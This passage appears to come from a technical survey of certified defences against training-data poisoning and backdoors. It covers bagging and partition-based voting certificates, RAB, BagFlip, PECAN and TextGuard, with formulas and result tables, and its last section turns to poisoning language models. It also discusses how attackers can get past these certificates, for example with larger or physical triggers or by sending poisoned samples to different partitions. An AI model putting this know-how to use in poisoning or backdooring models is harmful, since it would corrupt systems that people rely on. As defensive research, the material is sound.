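Let n be the size of the training set and k the size of each subsample, drawn at random with replacement. For one test input, let p₁ be the probability that a base classifier votes for the most popular label, p₂ the probability that it votes for the runner-up, and d = p₁ − p₂. Suppose the attacker modifies r training samples, changing their content, labels or both.

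1. A single draw misses the modified samples with probability 1 − r/n. A whole subsample misses them with probability q = (1 − r/n)^k.
2. Classifiers trained on those subsamples see only clean data, so the attack does not affect their votes.
3. The attacker may control the remaining share, 1 − q. In the worst case, all of these classifiers would have voted for the most popular label and now vote for the runner-up.
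4. The most popular label therefore keeps at least p₁ − (1 − q), and the runner-up gets at most p₂ + (1 − q).
5. The prediction is safe as long as the first number is larger than the second, which means d > 2(1 − q).
6. Inserting the formula for q and solving for r gives r < n(1 − (1 − d/2)^(1/k)).

The certified poisoning size is the largest whole number below this limit:

r* = ⌈n(1 − (1 − d/2)^(1/k)) − 1⌉

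The brackets mean rounding up, and the formula leaves out tiny rounding terms. The derivation does not depend on any property of the base classifier, so the certificate holds for every learning algorithm.

Two examples, with the dimensions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, show how much the result depends on the subsample size and the gap:

| | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples, n | 60,000 | 50,000 |
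| Subsample size, k | 100 | 500 |
| Gap between the top two labels, d | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share of base classifiers the attacker must control, d/2 | 40% | 20% |
| Limit before rounding | 305.7 | 22.3 |
| Certified poisoning size, r* | 305 | 22 |
| As a share of the training set | 0.51% | 0.04% |

If the digits' gap of 0.8 comes from vote shares of 90% and 10%, then 305 modified samples leave the most popular label with at least 50.07% of the votes and the runner-up with at most 49.93%. One more modified sample could reverse the order. Most of the difference between the two columns comes from the subsample size, since even with a gap of 0.8, the guarantee for the photograph ensemble would cover only 51 modified samples.

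Jia and colleagues give separate formulas for attackers who can only add or only delete samples. Adding samples does less damage than modifying them, because all the clean samples remain and the unaffected classifiers split their votes as before. In the two examples, the certified poisoning size rises to 353 and 33. Deleting samples does the least damage, and the ensemble for digits could withstand 957 deletions. The formula for modified samples is the strictest of the three and, in both examples, also covers attackers who combine all three methods.

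### What it means that the certificate is tight

Jia and colleagues also proved that their certificate is tight. For any number of poisoned samples above r*, there is a learning algorithm with the same vote probabilities, and a poisoned training set, for which the prediction changes or the vote is tied. Therefore, nobody can derive a larger certified poisoning size from n, k and the vote probabilities alone.

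An attack with 306 modified digits might still fail. The learning algorithm in the proof is artificial and switches its vote whenever a subsample contains even one modified sample. A real network trained on 100 digits will often give the same answer even if one of them has the wrong label. The ensemble may therefore withstand many more poisoned samples than the certificate guarantees, but the defender has no proof.

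A defender can improve the theorem's guarantee in two ways, by using more information than the vote probabilities or by choosing the subsamples differently. Later methods do one or both.

### Estimating the votes

There are about 10^478 possible subsamples of 100 from 60,000 samples, too many to calculate the vote probabilities exactly. Jia and colleagues estimate them by training N base classifiers, usually 1,000, on random subsamples and counting their votes. A standard method for binomial counts then gives a lower bound on p₁ and an upper bound on p₂. The certificate uses the gap between the two bounds, and the ensemble abstains if the lower bound is not above the upper one.

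The same base classifiers classify all the test inputs, so the bounds have to hold for every input at once. Jia and colleagues allowed a total error probability of 0.1% for 10,000 test images. Dividing this among the images and their ten possible labels gives each bound an error probability of one in 100 million.

Using these conservative bounds lowers the certified poisoning size. Suppose 900 of 1,000 base classifiers vote for one label and 100 for another. The bounds are then about 0.838 and 0.162, so the gap falls from 0.8 to 0.676, and the certified poisoning size for the digits falls from 305 to 246. The gap shrinks much more when the vote is close. If one label gets 500 votes and the runner-up 300, it falls from 0.2 to less than 0.03. Training more base classifiers brings the bounds closer to the true probabilities.

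### Results and the choice of subsample size

On MNIST, with k = 100 and 1,000 base classifiers, Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% at 100 poisoned samples. This means that the ensemble classified 91.1% of the test images correctly and that no choice of 100 poisoned samples could have changed those answers, even if the attacker chose a different 100 to target each image.

At 50 poisoned samples on MNIST-1-7, bagging with k = 50 had a certified accuracy of 96.95%. Earlier certified defences, which add random noise to the training process or the training data, had a certified accuracy of zero. They also took longer, because they train every classifier on the entire training set.

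Increasing the subsample size k makes the ensemble more accurate when there is no attack, but certified accuracy then falls faster as the number of poisoned samples rises. For a fixed vote gap, doubling k roughly halves the certified poisoning size. But a very small k narrows the gap, because classifiers trained on very little data make more mistakes and disagree more often. Jia and colleagues used k = 30 by default for MNIST and k = 500 for CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to classify.

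The results on CIFAR-10 were much weaker. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports that methods based on random subsamples, including that of Jia and colleagues, certify less than 40% of the test images with 10 poisoned samples and less than 25% with 20.

Jia and colleagues raised their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 significantly by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. Each base classifier then only had to learn to use that network's features, and 100 images per subsample were enough for that. They assumed that nobody had poisoned the ImageNet network. All the base classifiers share it, so a backdoor in it could affect every vote, and the certificate would not cover that.

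### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, remove the randomness by making sure that each sample reaches only one base classifier. Their method works as follows:

1. Compute a hash of each training sample, a number that depends only on the sample itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Use the remainder after dividing this number by the number of partitions to assign the sample to a partition.
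3. Train one base classifier on each partition.
4. Predict the label with the most votes, choosing the label with the lower index if there is a tie.

The hash must not depend on other samples. If the method assigned samples by their position in a list, one insertion near the top could move all the later samples to other partitions and change every base classifier.

An added or deleted sample changes one partition and therefore at most one vote. Moving a vote from the leading label to the runner-up reduces the lead by two, so the certificate is half the lead, rounded down:

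certified size = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋

If the runner-up would win a tie, it counts as having one extra vote. Suppose 35 of 50 base classifiers vote for "truck" and 10 for "deer". The ensemble can withstand 12 added samples, because "truck" would still win by at least 23 to 22. Modifying a sample can change its hash and move it to another partition, so each modification counts as one deletion and one insertion. The ensemble is therefore guaranteed to withstand only six modified samples.

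The certificate is exact only if the same partition always produces the same classifier. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the samples in each partition before training and fix the random seed. The training code they had adopted also normalised the images with constants calculated from the whole training set, so a single poisoned sample could have slightly influenced every base classifier, and they corrected this.

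The median certificate below is the number of insertions or deletions that the ensemble provably withstands on at least half of the test images. The total training times are for a single graphics processor, though a developer can train on the partitions in parallel.

| Data | Partitions | Average samples per partition | Average accuracy of a base classifier | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median certificate | Total training time |
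|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5 hours |
| GTSRB road signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| GTSRB road signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

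On MNIST, 3,000 classifiers that are each wrong about half the time reach 93.4% accuracy when they vote together, because their wrong votes are spread over many labels. On the other two data sets, smaller partitions reduce accuracy so much that the median certificate falls. More partitions can still help against larger attacks, because the certificate cannot exceed half the number of partitions. In tests by Wang and colleagues, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20 poisoned samples was 19.4% with 50 partitions and 34.0% with 250.

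These figures are better than those for random subsamples on CIFAR-10, but the formula for Deep Partition Aggregation does not give a larger guarantee. With 600 partitions of 100 digits and a vote of 90% to 10%, it certifies about 240 added samples, compared with 353 for bagging with known vote probabilities. Random subsamples will sometimes contain several poisoned samples, which wastes part of the attack, while an attacker who knows the hash can send every poisoned sample to a different partition. Deep Partition Aggregation may do better in practice because it counts the votes exactly instead of estimating their probabilities, which matters most when votes are close. The tests also used different networks, so the voting method may not explain the whole difference.

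Its certificate also has no error probability, which Wang and colleagues consider an advantage for an online service. With random subsamples, the risk of at least one false certificate grows with the number of inputs, which is potentially unlimited for such a service.

Levine and Feizi designed another version for attackers who can change labels but not images. Each base classifier learns from all the images and ignores only the labels outside its own partition. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions, this version had 89.0% accuracy and a median certificate of 392 changed labels. It does not protect against backdoors, which require changes to the images.

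### Finite aggregation

Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that every poisoned sample moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up. But some partitions already vote for the runner-up, so poisoning them doesn't help the attacker. Wang and colleagues' finite aggregation method uses this to calculate a larger certificate.

Finite Aggregation splits the data into many small parts, copies each part into several larger subsets, and trains a classifier on each subset. If it starts from 50 partitions and copies each part into 32 subsets, there are 1,600 parts and 1,600 subsets, each made up of 32 parts. As with the original 50 partitions, each classifier trains on about a fiftieth of the data, and a poisoned sample reaches a fiftieth of the classifiers.

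The certificate depends on how the classifiers that share a part currently vote. Let m be the original number of partitions, a the share of these classifiers that vote for the winner, and b the share that vote for the runner-up. A poisoned sample in that part can reduce the winner's lead, measured as a share of all votes, by at most

(1 + a − b)/m

Deep Partition Aggregation has to assume that every poisoned sample reduces the lead by the maximum, 2/m. To certify a prediction against r poisoned samples, finite aggregation adds up the r largest reductions and checks that the lead is greater than their sum.

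For example, suppose classifiers trained on ten partitions vote 7 to 3 for "cat" over "dog". Two added samples can produce a tie. Finite aggregation with four copies would train 40 classifiers, which might vote 28 to 12. If each part of the training data is used by at least one classifier that already votes "dog", a poisoned sample can change at most three votes from "cat" to "dog", reducing the lead of 16 by at most six. After two such samples, "cat" still leads by at least four.

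The largest gains, all with 32 copies, were as follows:

| Data | Original partitions | Poisoned samples | Certified accuracy, Deep Partition Aggregation | Certified accuracy, finite aggregation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 300 | 77.12% | 80.17% | 3.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 46.44% | 50.31% | 3.87 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 15 | 30.19% | 34.96% | 4.77 |

Accuracy without an attack hardly changed. But 32 copies require 32 times as many base classifiers. At the speed that Levine and Feizi report, training the CIFAR-10 ensemble would take about 40 hours instead of 75 minutes, and classifying an image would require running 1,600 networks instead of 50.

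### Run-off elections

*Run-Off Election* (2023) holds the vote in two rounds. Each base classifier first votes for its highest-scoring label, as usual. In the second round, each classifier chooses between the two labels with the most votes, picking the one it scored higher. This requires no additional training, because the second round uses scores that the classifiers have already computed.

The run-off also uses the preferences of classifiers that voted for neither of the top two labels. Suppose 100 classifiers give 40 votes to "cat", 30 to "dog" and 30 to other labels. In an ordinary vote, five poisoned samples could produce a tie. If 25 of the 30 classifiers that chose other labels prefer "cat" to "dog", "cat" wins the second round 65 to 35. The attacker would then need 15 poisoned samples for a tie, provided the same two labels stay in the run-off. A certificate must also cover the first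 round, where the attacker could try to push "cat" out of the top two or replace "dog" with a stronger opponent.

### Hash bagging and collective certificates

Jia and colleagues' certificate applies to the vote over all possible subsamples. A real ensemble uses a limited number of them, so some training samples appear in more subsamples than others by chance. With 50 subsamples of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each image appears in one subsample on average, but a few of the 50,000 appear in six or seven. An attacker who knows which subsamples contain which images can modify just those few. Modifying five of them may be enough to affect more than half of the base classifiers, in which case no prediction is guaranteed.

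*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes hash bagging, which chooses the subsamples with hash functions. The first function divides the data into as many subsamples as fit without overlap. If the defender wants more base classifiers, each further function divides the same data in a different way. An added sample then reaches at most one subsample per hash function. Hash bagging works with any number and size of subsamples, and with a single hash function it is the same as Deep Partition Aggregation.

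Chen, Li and colleagues also calculate a collective certificate, which bounds the number of predictions that one attack could change at the same time. An ordinary certificate covers each test input separately, as if the attacker could design a new poisoned training set for each one. But the attacker has to choose a single set, and the samples that would change one prediction may not change another. Finding the exact maximum takes too long for large test sets, so they divide the test set into small groups, find the maximum for each group and add up the results. The sum may overestimate the true maximum but never underestimates it.

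They report the following certified accuracies for 50 base classifiers, with a modified sample counting as two in hash bagging:

| Data | Poisoned samples | Ordinary bagging | Hash bagging | Hash bagging with collective certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 0% | 86.4% | 87.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0% | 82.5% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0% | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0% | 47.1% | 51.1% |

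The zeros are consistent with the results of Jia and colleagues, whose certificate assumes random subsamples that the attacker cannot predict. But they show that a developer who uses ordinary bagging with few base classifiers should keep the random draws secret.

Most of the gain in the table comes from using hashes, which Deep Partition Aggregation already does. In a separate test, robustness was highest when the subsamples did not overlap and declined slightly when Chen, Li and colleagues added more subsamples. Hash bagging's greater flexibility therefore does not strengthen the guarantee by itself. The improvement over Deep Partition Aggregation comes from the collective certificate, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three to four percentage points without additional training.

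### What an adaptive attacker can still do

The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, as long as they poison no more than the certified number of samples. The proofs allow poisoned samples to have any content and any labels, so they also cover Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the certificates also apply to inputs with a trigger, provided that the trigger would not fool a model trained without poisoned data.

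A defender can calculate a certificate after the attack, without clean data. If a prediction by the ensemble trained on the poisoned set is certified against 20 changes, it would be the same for every training set within 20 changes of the poisoned one. That includes the original clean set if the attacker made no more than 20 changes. In that case, the attack did not alter the prediction, although the prediction may still be wrong for other reasons.

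An attacker can still remove certificates without changing any predictions. Every poisoned sample that reduces the winning class's lead also reduces the certified size the defender calculates. Chen, Li and colleagues point out that experiments on certified defences usually use clean training sets, so a defender under attack may have fewer certified predictions than the published figures suggest.

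The guarantee does not cover attacks that poison more images than the certified number, and many practical attacks do. Turner and colleagues needed about 75 altered images for an effective backdoor on CIFAR-10. With 500 images per subsample, bagging cannot certify more than 69 modified images even if every base classifier votes for the same label. Deep Partition Aggregation with 50 partitions cannot certify more than 25 added or 12 modified images. The vote might still defeat such an attack, since a few poisoned images in a partition may not be enough to teach a classifier the trigger, but only an experiment could show this.

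More training data help if the attacker can add only a fixed number of samples, but not if the attacker controls a fixed share of the data. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could afford to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M. For a prediction with a gap of 0.8 to withstand that rate, each subsample could contain at most about 5,100 images, however large the whole collection was, which is too few for a model that matches pictures with captions to learn much.

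### The price in accuracy and computation

Training the ensemble need not take much longer than training one model. In the MNIST test, 1,000 subsamples of 100 digits each contained 100,000 images in total, less than twice the original training set. The ensemble adds more computation at prediction time, because each input must be run through all 1,000 networks.

The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid. With 50 partitions, Deep Partition Aggregation classified 70.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the ordinary networks in Qi and colleagues' tests reached about 92%. The loss was much smaller on MNIST, where the ensemble reached 95.9%, compared with 99.5% for the clean network in *BadNets*.

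Bagging suppresses patterns that appear in only a few training samples, whether or not an attacker supplied them. If 50 of 50,000 photographs show a rare kind of bird, about 61% of subsamples of 500 contain none of them. Most base classifiers are then trained without an example of the bird, and the ensemble may misclassify it for the same reason that a trigger in 50 poisoned images does not change the ensemble's prediction.

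This trade-off may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean samples to make accurate predictions, the maximum number of poisoned samples that a training set of N samples can tolerate is proportional to N/n. If a classifier needs 1,000 images, a set of 50,000 could tolerate on the order of 50 poisoned ones. The paper proves the conjecture in several special cases. If it holds generally, Deep Partition Aggregation and finite aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as their base classifiers learn from as few samples as possible.

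Larger gains would then have to come from base classifiers that need less data rather than from better ways of counting votes. Using ImageNet features, as Jia and colleagues did, is one way to reduce the data needed, but the defence then also depends on the ImageNet network's training data being clean.

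## Guarantees when the attacker also alters the test input

Majority voting limits how much poisoned training data can change the prediction for a given input. A backdoor attacker also adds a trigger to that input, and the guarantee for the original input does not apply to the triggered one. Several defences are meant to extend the guarantee to triggered inputs, but most published results cover only very small triggers.

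### What a voting certificate guarantees for a triggered input

Let A(D, x) be the label that a defence gives to input x after training on data D. Let D′ be the poisoned version of D, and x′ the version of x with the trigger. If the number of poisoned samples stays within the certified limit, the certificates of Jia and colleagues and Levine and Feizi guarantee that

A(D′, x′) = A(D, x′)

The ensemble gives the triggered image the same label it would have given that image after training on clean data. Because both labels are for the triggered image, the guarantee does not limit how much the trigger itself changes the prediction, and the label may be wrong.

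Suppose 50 base classifiers, each trained on its own partition of clean road-sign data, vote on a stop sign with and without a sticker:

| Image | Votes for "stop" | Votes for "speed limit" | Other votes | Prediction | Added samples it can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sticker | 41 | 6 | 3 | stop | 17 |
| Small sticker | 30 | 17 | 3 | stop | 6 |
| Sticker over the lettering | 18 | 27 | 5 | speed limit | 4 |

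An attacker who adds ten poisoned samples cannot change the prediction for the sign without a sticker. With the small sticker on the sign, the same ten samples could flip ten votes and change the count from 30 to 17 to 20 to 27, which reverses the prediction. The sticker over the lettering makes the ensemble misclassify the sign even without poisoning, so the certificate only guarantees that poisoning won't change the wrong prediction.

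Researchers calculate published certified accuracies on ordinary test images, like the one in the first row. A defender could add a trigger to the test images and recalculate the certificates, but only for triggers they had thought of. Certified accuracy may change only slightly if the trigger has little effect on a clean model. In one of Tran and colleagues' tests, a network trained on clean data gave the attacker's label to only 1.2% of aeroplane images containing the trigger.

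A full guarantee against backdoors would be

A(D′, x′) = A(D, x)

The triggered image then gets the label that the original image would have received after training on clean data. Certificates that cover only changes to the test input are also insufficient, because they hold only if the attacker did not alter the training set. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) reports that backdoor attacks broke defences of both kinds. This does not contradict the defences' certificates, which do not cover attacks that alter both the training set and the test input.

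### RAB

One way to certify a prediction against small changes to the test input is randomised smoothing. The defender classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. A small change hardly affects the range of noisy copies, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends this idea by treating training and prediction as one function and adding noise to the training data too. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, developed a similar method that works as follows:

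1. Make N copies of the training set and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every sample in each copy.
2. Train one model on each copy.
3. Draw one fixed noise vector for each model, using a hash of the model file as the random seed.
4. Add this vector to every test input before that model classifies it, and count the models' votes.
5. Calculate a lower bound p_A on the probability of the leading label and an upper bound p_B on that of the runner-up.
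6. Return the leading label if the certificate covers the assumed trigger size and number of poisoned samples. Otherwise, abstain.

If the attacker adds the same pattern δ to r training samples, the certificate requires

‖δ‖ < σ/(2√r) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and votes bounded at 90% and 10%, the right-hand side is 0.64/√r. The guarantee then holds for a trigger of size 0.1 in up to 41 training samples, whatever the size of the training set.

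Weber and colleagues' general theorem allows changes to both the training data and the test input, but their backdoor certificate bounds only the changes to the training data. It therefore has the same form as a voting certificate, A(D′, x′) = A(D, x′). The method adds fixed noise to the test input to improve accuracy, because models trained on noisy images do poorly on images without noise. The certificate also leaves out the effect of wrong labels, because it compares training with and without the trigger pattern, using the attacker's labels in both cases.

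The experiments used triggers of size 0.1 in three forms: one pixel, four pixels, and a noise pattern blended over the whole image. Weber and colleagues tested only triggered images that had fooled an ordinary model, so the ordinary model's accuracy on them is zero by definition. The results for the one-pixel trigger were:

| Data | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Clean accuracy, RAB | Triggered images correct, RAB | Correct and certified, RAB | Triggered images correct, activation clustering |
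|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| ImageNette, ten classes of ImageNet | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% | 44.7% |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was low even for the ordinary model, probably because the researchers adapted pretrained models using only about 50 images (0.1% of the training set).

The gap between 41.2% and 23.5% on MNIST is the share of images that RAB classified correctly under the tested attack but could not certify. Another attack of the same size might succeed on some of these images, or the certified bound may be too loose. Activation clustering did better than RAB on MNIST but offers no guarantee, and it detected none of the poison in Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks.

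RAB needs 1,000 trained networks for MNIST or CIFAR-10. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which take a vote among the most similar training samples, don't need this repeated training because Weber and colleagues can calculate the effect of the noise on them exactly. On a spam data set with 57 features per email, this version certified between 33% and 42% of the triggered emails that had fooled an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, it certified less than 2% of the equivalent images.

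### BagFlip

RAB trains every model on the whole training set, so every poisoned sample affects every model. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2022) combines random noise with small subsamples:

1. Draw k training samples at random with replacement.
2. Keep each feature of these samples with probability ρ, and otherwise replace it with another possible value. If the attacker might change labels, treat the labels in the same way.
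3. Train a model on the result.
4. Alter the test input's features in the same way and let the model classify it.
5. Repeat this for 1,000 models and return the majority label.

The features can take only a few values. On MNIST, for example, each pixel becomes black or white. The certificate covers an attacker who changes up to s features in the test input and in each of up to r training samples. Within those limits, it gives the full guarantee, A(D′, x′) = A(D, x), with 99.9% confidence.

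The random flips work by making the clean and triggered images harder to tell apart. If a trigger turns one black pixel white and ρ is 0.8, that pixel is white in 20% of the randomly flipped copies of the clean image and 80% of those of the triggered image. Any given copy is therefore at most four times as likely to come from the triggered image as from the clean one. If 5% of the votes on the clean image are wrong, at most 20% can be wrong on the triggered image, so the correct label keeps its majority.

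For a one-pixel trigger, the guarantee holds as long as fewer than 12.5% of the votes on the clean image are wrong. A two-pixel trigger raises the factor from 4 to 16, which lowers the limit to about 3%. This calculation does not include the poisoned training samples, which add similar factors whenever they enter a subsample, although bagging keeps many of them out.

Zhang and colleagues compared BagFlip with the two earlier methods on pairs of classes. These are the certified accuracies when the attacker can change one feature:

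| Data | Poison rate | Earlier method | BagFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ones and sevens | 0% | 36% | 81% |
| MNIST, ones and sevens | 0.5% | 0% | 60% |
| MNIST, zeros and ones | 0% | 74.4% | 98.0% |
| MNIST, zeros and ones | 3% | 0% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplanes and birds | 0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplanes and birds | 0.2% | 0% | 29.2% |

The earlier method for ones and sevens comes from *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, and the earlier method for the other pairs is RAB. At a poison rate of 0%, the attacker changes only the test input.

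The formula for RAB explains why it scores zero at 3% poison. Changing one pixel from black to white has size 1, ten times the size of the changes in Weber and colleagues' tests. With σ = 2, the strongest noise in the comparison, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models would guarantee protection against only about 24 samples with such a trigger, while 3% of the images of zeros and ones is about 380.

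BagFlip's results also depend on a narrow definition of the attack. For zeros and ones and for the CIFAR-10 images, the attacker may change a feature but not the label. For ones and sevens, a changed label counts as one change, so the attacker may alter a pixel or the label of each sample, but not both. The one-pixel attack in *BadNets* altered both, so none of the limits in the table cover it. They do cover the attack that adds a trigger to correctly labelled images, but Turner and colleagues found that this attack works poorly.

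On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, BagFlip certified no images, even without poisoned training data. According to Zhang and colleagues' later paper, models for CIFAR-10 cannot tolerate the amount of noise the certificate requires.

Training 1,000 models for MNIST took about 16 hours on one graphics processor, and calculating the certificates took another two. The earlier method for ones and sevens would need about 8,000 terabytes of memory for the full MNIST data, so its published result uses a training set of 100 images.

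### PECAN

PECAN avoids adding noise to the training data by handling the two changes separately. It limits the effect of poisoned samples by partitioning the data, as in Deep Partition Aggregation. For the trigger, it uses existing certificates against changes to the test input:

1. Use a hash function to divide the training data into partitions, and train one network on each.
2. For a given test input, check whether each network provably keeps its prediction under every allowed change to that input.
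3. Find the label with the most votes.
4. Count N₁ certified votes for this label, N₂ certified votes for the runner-up and N₃ networks without a certificate.
5. Calculate the number of added or deleted training samples that the prediction can withstand:

certified size = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃) / 2⌋

If the runner-up would win a tie, the method subtracts one more vote before dividing. Networks without a certificate count against the winner because a trigger might switch all their votes to the runner-up.

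Suppose that 30 of the 41 networks voting "stop" for the plain sign are certified, along with four of the six voting "speed limit" and one of the other three. The remaining 15 have no certificate. The certified size is then ⌊(30 − 4 − 15)/2⌋ = 5, compared with 17 for the ordinary vote. After five poisoned samples, "stop" has at least 25 votes and "speed limit" at most 24, whatever trigger within the allowed size the attacker adds.

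This is again the full guarantee, A(D′, x′) = A(D, x). A defender can also calculate it after an attack, without the clean data, as with an ordinary voting certificate. If PECAN certifies its prediction for a triggered image, and the attack stayed within the limits, then training on the clean data would have given the same prediction for the clean image.

Unlike BagFlip, PECAN sets no limit on how much the attacker changes each training sample, including its label. It limits only the number of changed samples and the trigger on the test input. As in Deep Partition Aggregation, a modified sample counts as two changes, so the five changes in the example cover only two modified samples.

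Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN against changes to one feature on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMBER, a collection of 600,000 training programs for malware detection. Its certified accuracy was well above BagFlip's on all three, and calculating the certificates took seconds instead of hours. The number of modified training examples PECAN can certify against depends on the number of partitions. With 3,000 partitions on MNIST, the most they used, the limit is 750 images, or 1.25% of the training set. With 400 partitions on EMBER, it is 100 programs, or less than 0.02%.

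PECAN was also tested against two backdoor attacks. One used patches on images, as in *BadNets*. The other altered harmless programs by changing the features that mattered most to a malware detector, so that the detector learned to treat the changed features as signs of a harmless program. PECAN cut the average success rate of the patch attack from 90.24% to 0.67%, and that of the malware attack from 66.37% to 2.19%.

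In these figures, Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if PECAN's wrong prediction comes with a certificate for the assumed poison rate. They count predictions with a smaller certificate as abstentions, so an attack that makes PECAN abstain counts as a failure. The figures therefore don't mean that PECAN classified nearly all the triggered inputs correctly. In malware detection, someone would still have to decide whether to run the programs on which it abstained.

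### TextGuard

A trigger in text may be a single added word, and the attacker can add it to many training texts. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides the words of each text among the base classifiers instead of dividing the texts. A hash function assigns every word to one of several groups. Each classifier trains only on the words in its group and the labels of the texts they came from. At test time, the method divides the new text the same way, and the classifiers vote.

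Because the same word always goes to the same group, a trigger of t different words can reach at most t classifiers, in training and at test time alike. The prediction is therefore safe from the trigger if

t ≤ ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋

with one vote less for the winner if the runner-up would win a tie. Suppose nine classifiers vote 7 to 2 that a film review is negative. Two trigger words could change the vote to 5 to 4, so the prediction stays the same, but three could reverse it.

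This condition doesn't depend on the poison rate. Even if the attacker adds "qzv" to half of the training reviews, only one classifier learns from it. But the guarantee assumes that the attacker uses the same few words throughout, since different trigger words in different reviews would reach more classifiers.

Dividing the words among the classifiers limits the effect of the trigger but not of wrong labels. If the attacker takes a negative review, adds "qzv" and labels it "positive", the classifiers that don't receive "qzv" still train on the review's other words with the wrong label. The guarantee from a simple vote count therefore holds only for poisoned texts that keep their correct labels.

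The number of groups involves a trade-off similar to the one in bagging. With more groups, the guarantee can cover a longer trigger, but each classifier receives fewer words of every text. A classifier that receives "good" without the preceding "not" may misclassify the review.

### Whether real triggers fit within the limits

The single bright pixel in *BadNets* fits within the one-feature limit that Zhang and colleagues used on MNIST. Colour images are harder because each pixel has three features, one for each colour, so a one-feature limit on CIFAR-10 covers a change in one colour of one pixel. The 3 × 3 sticker in Schulth and colleagues' tests could change 27 features.

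A blended trigger changes nearly every feature a little, and RAB's limit of 0.1 on total size is extremely small when spread over a whole image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit allows an average change of about 0.0036 to each of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels, which is less than one step on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A blend that changed every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 would have a size of about 2.8.

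PECAN can use any deterministic certificate for the test input, so it does not have to keep the one-feature limit. In the patch test, Zhang and colleagues used a certificate designed for patches, which are more like a sticker on a road sign. PECAN's guarantees may improve as researchers find better certificates against changes to test inputs. But each network still has to learn from its own small partition, and allowing a larger trigger will leave more networks without a certificate.

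Some triggers do not fit any limit on the number or size of pixel changes. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that certification does not protect against physical triggers or triggers that are meaningful features of the scene. Real sunglasses, for instance, also cast shadows and look different from different camera angles. The paper also notes that some small changes should change the model's answer. A horizontal line at the top of a handwritten "1" can turn it into a "7", and a model certified to ignore the line would then be wrong.

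An adaptive attacker who knows the largest trigger a defence is certified against can choose a larger one. The attack may still fail, since a defence can work beyond its certified limits, but the defender then has to rely on measured results, as with a filter.

### Guarantees in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has extended these guarantees to language models and looked for new ways to calculate them. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He et al., 2025) describes a method that adds noise to a model's parameters and to parts of the input text. The method first searches for the parts of the text where changes are most likely to affect the answer, then concentrates the noise there. The defender doesn't need the poisoned training data, so the method would help a company that downloads a pretrained model.

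He et al. report that their method certifies robustness to larger changes than earlier methods do. They measure changes by edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring elements. Adding a rare word to a sentence takes few edits, but a trigger based on a particular writing style could require rewriting most of the text.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) builds on differential privacy, which uses randomness to limit how much any one training sample can affect the result. Differential privacy alone may not be enough, since certified accuracy did not improve significantly when Weber and colleagues combined RAB with differentially private networks.

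*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) uses f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. BagFlip's certificate also depends on comparing two distributions, those of the random samples that clean and poisoned data would produce. A tighter comparison could certify more predictions with the same amount of noise, but it would not restore the accuracy a model loses by training on noisy data.

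## Filtering the training data of language models

Most of the defences described so far protect classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and writes answers of any length. Developers usually train it in two stages. Pretraining uses a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can poison either stage, but some defences are practical only for fine-tuning.

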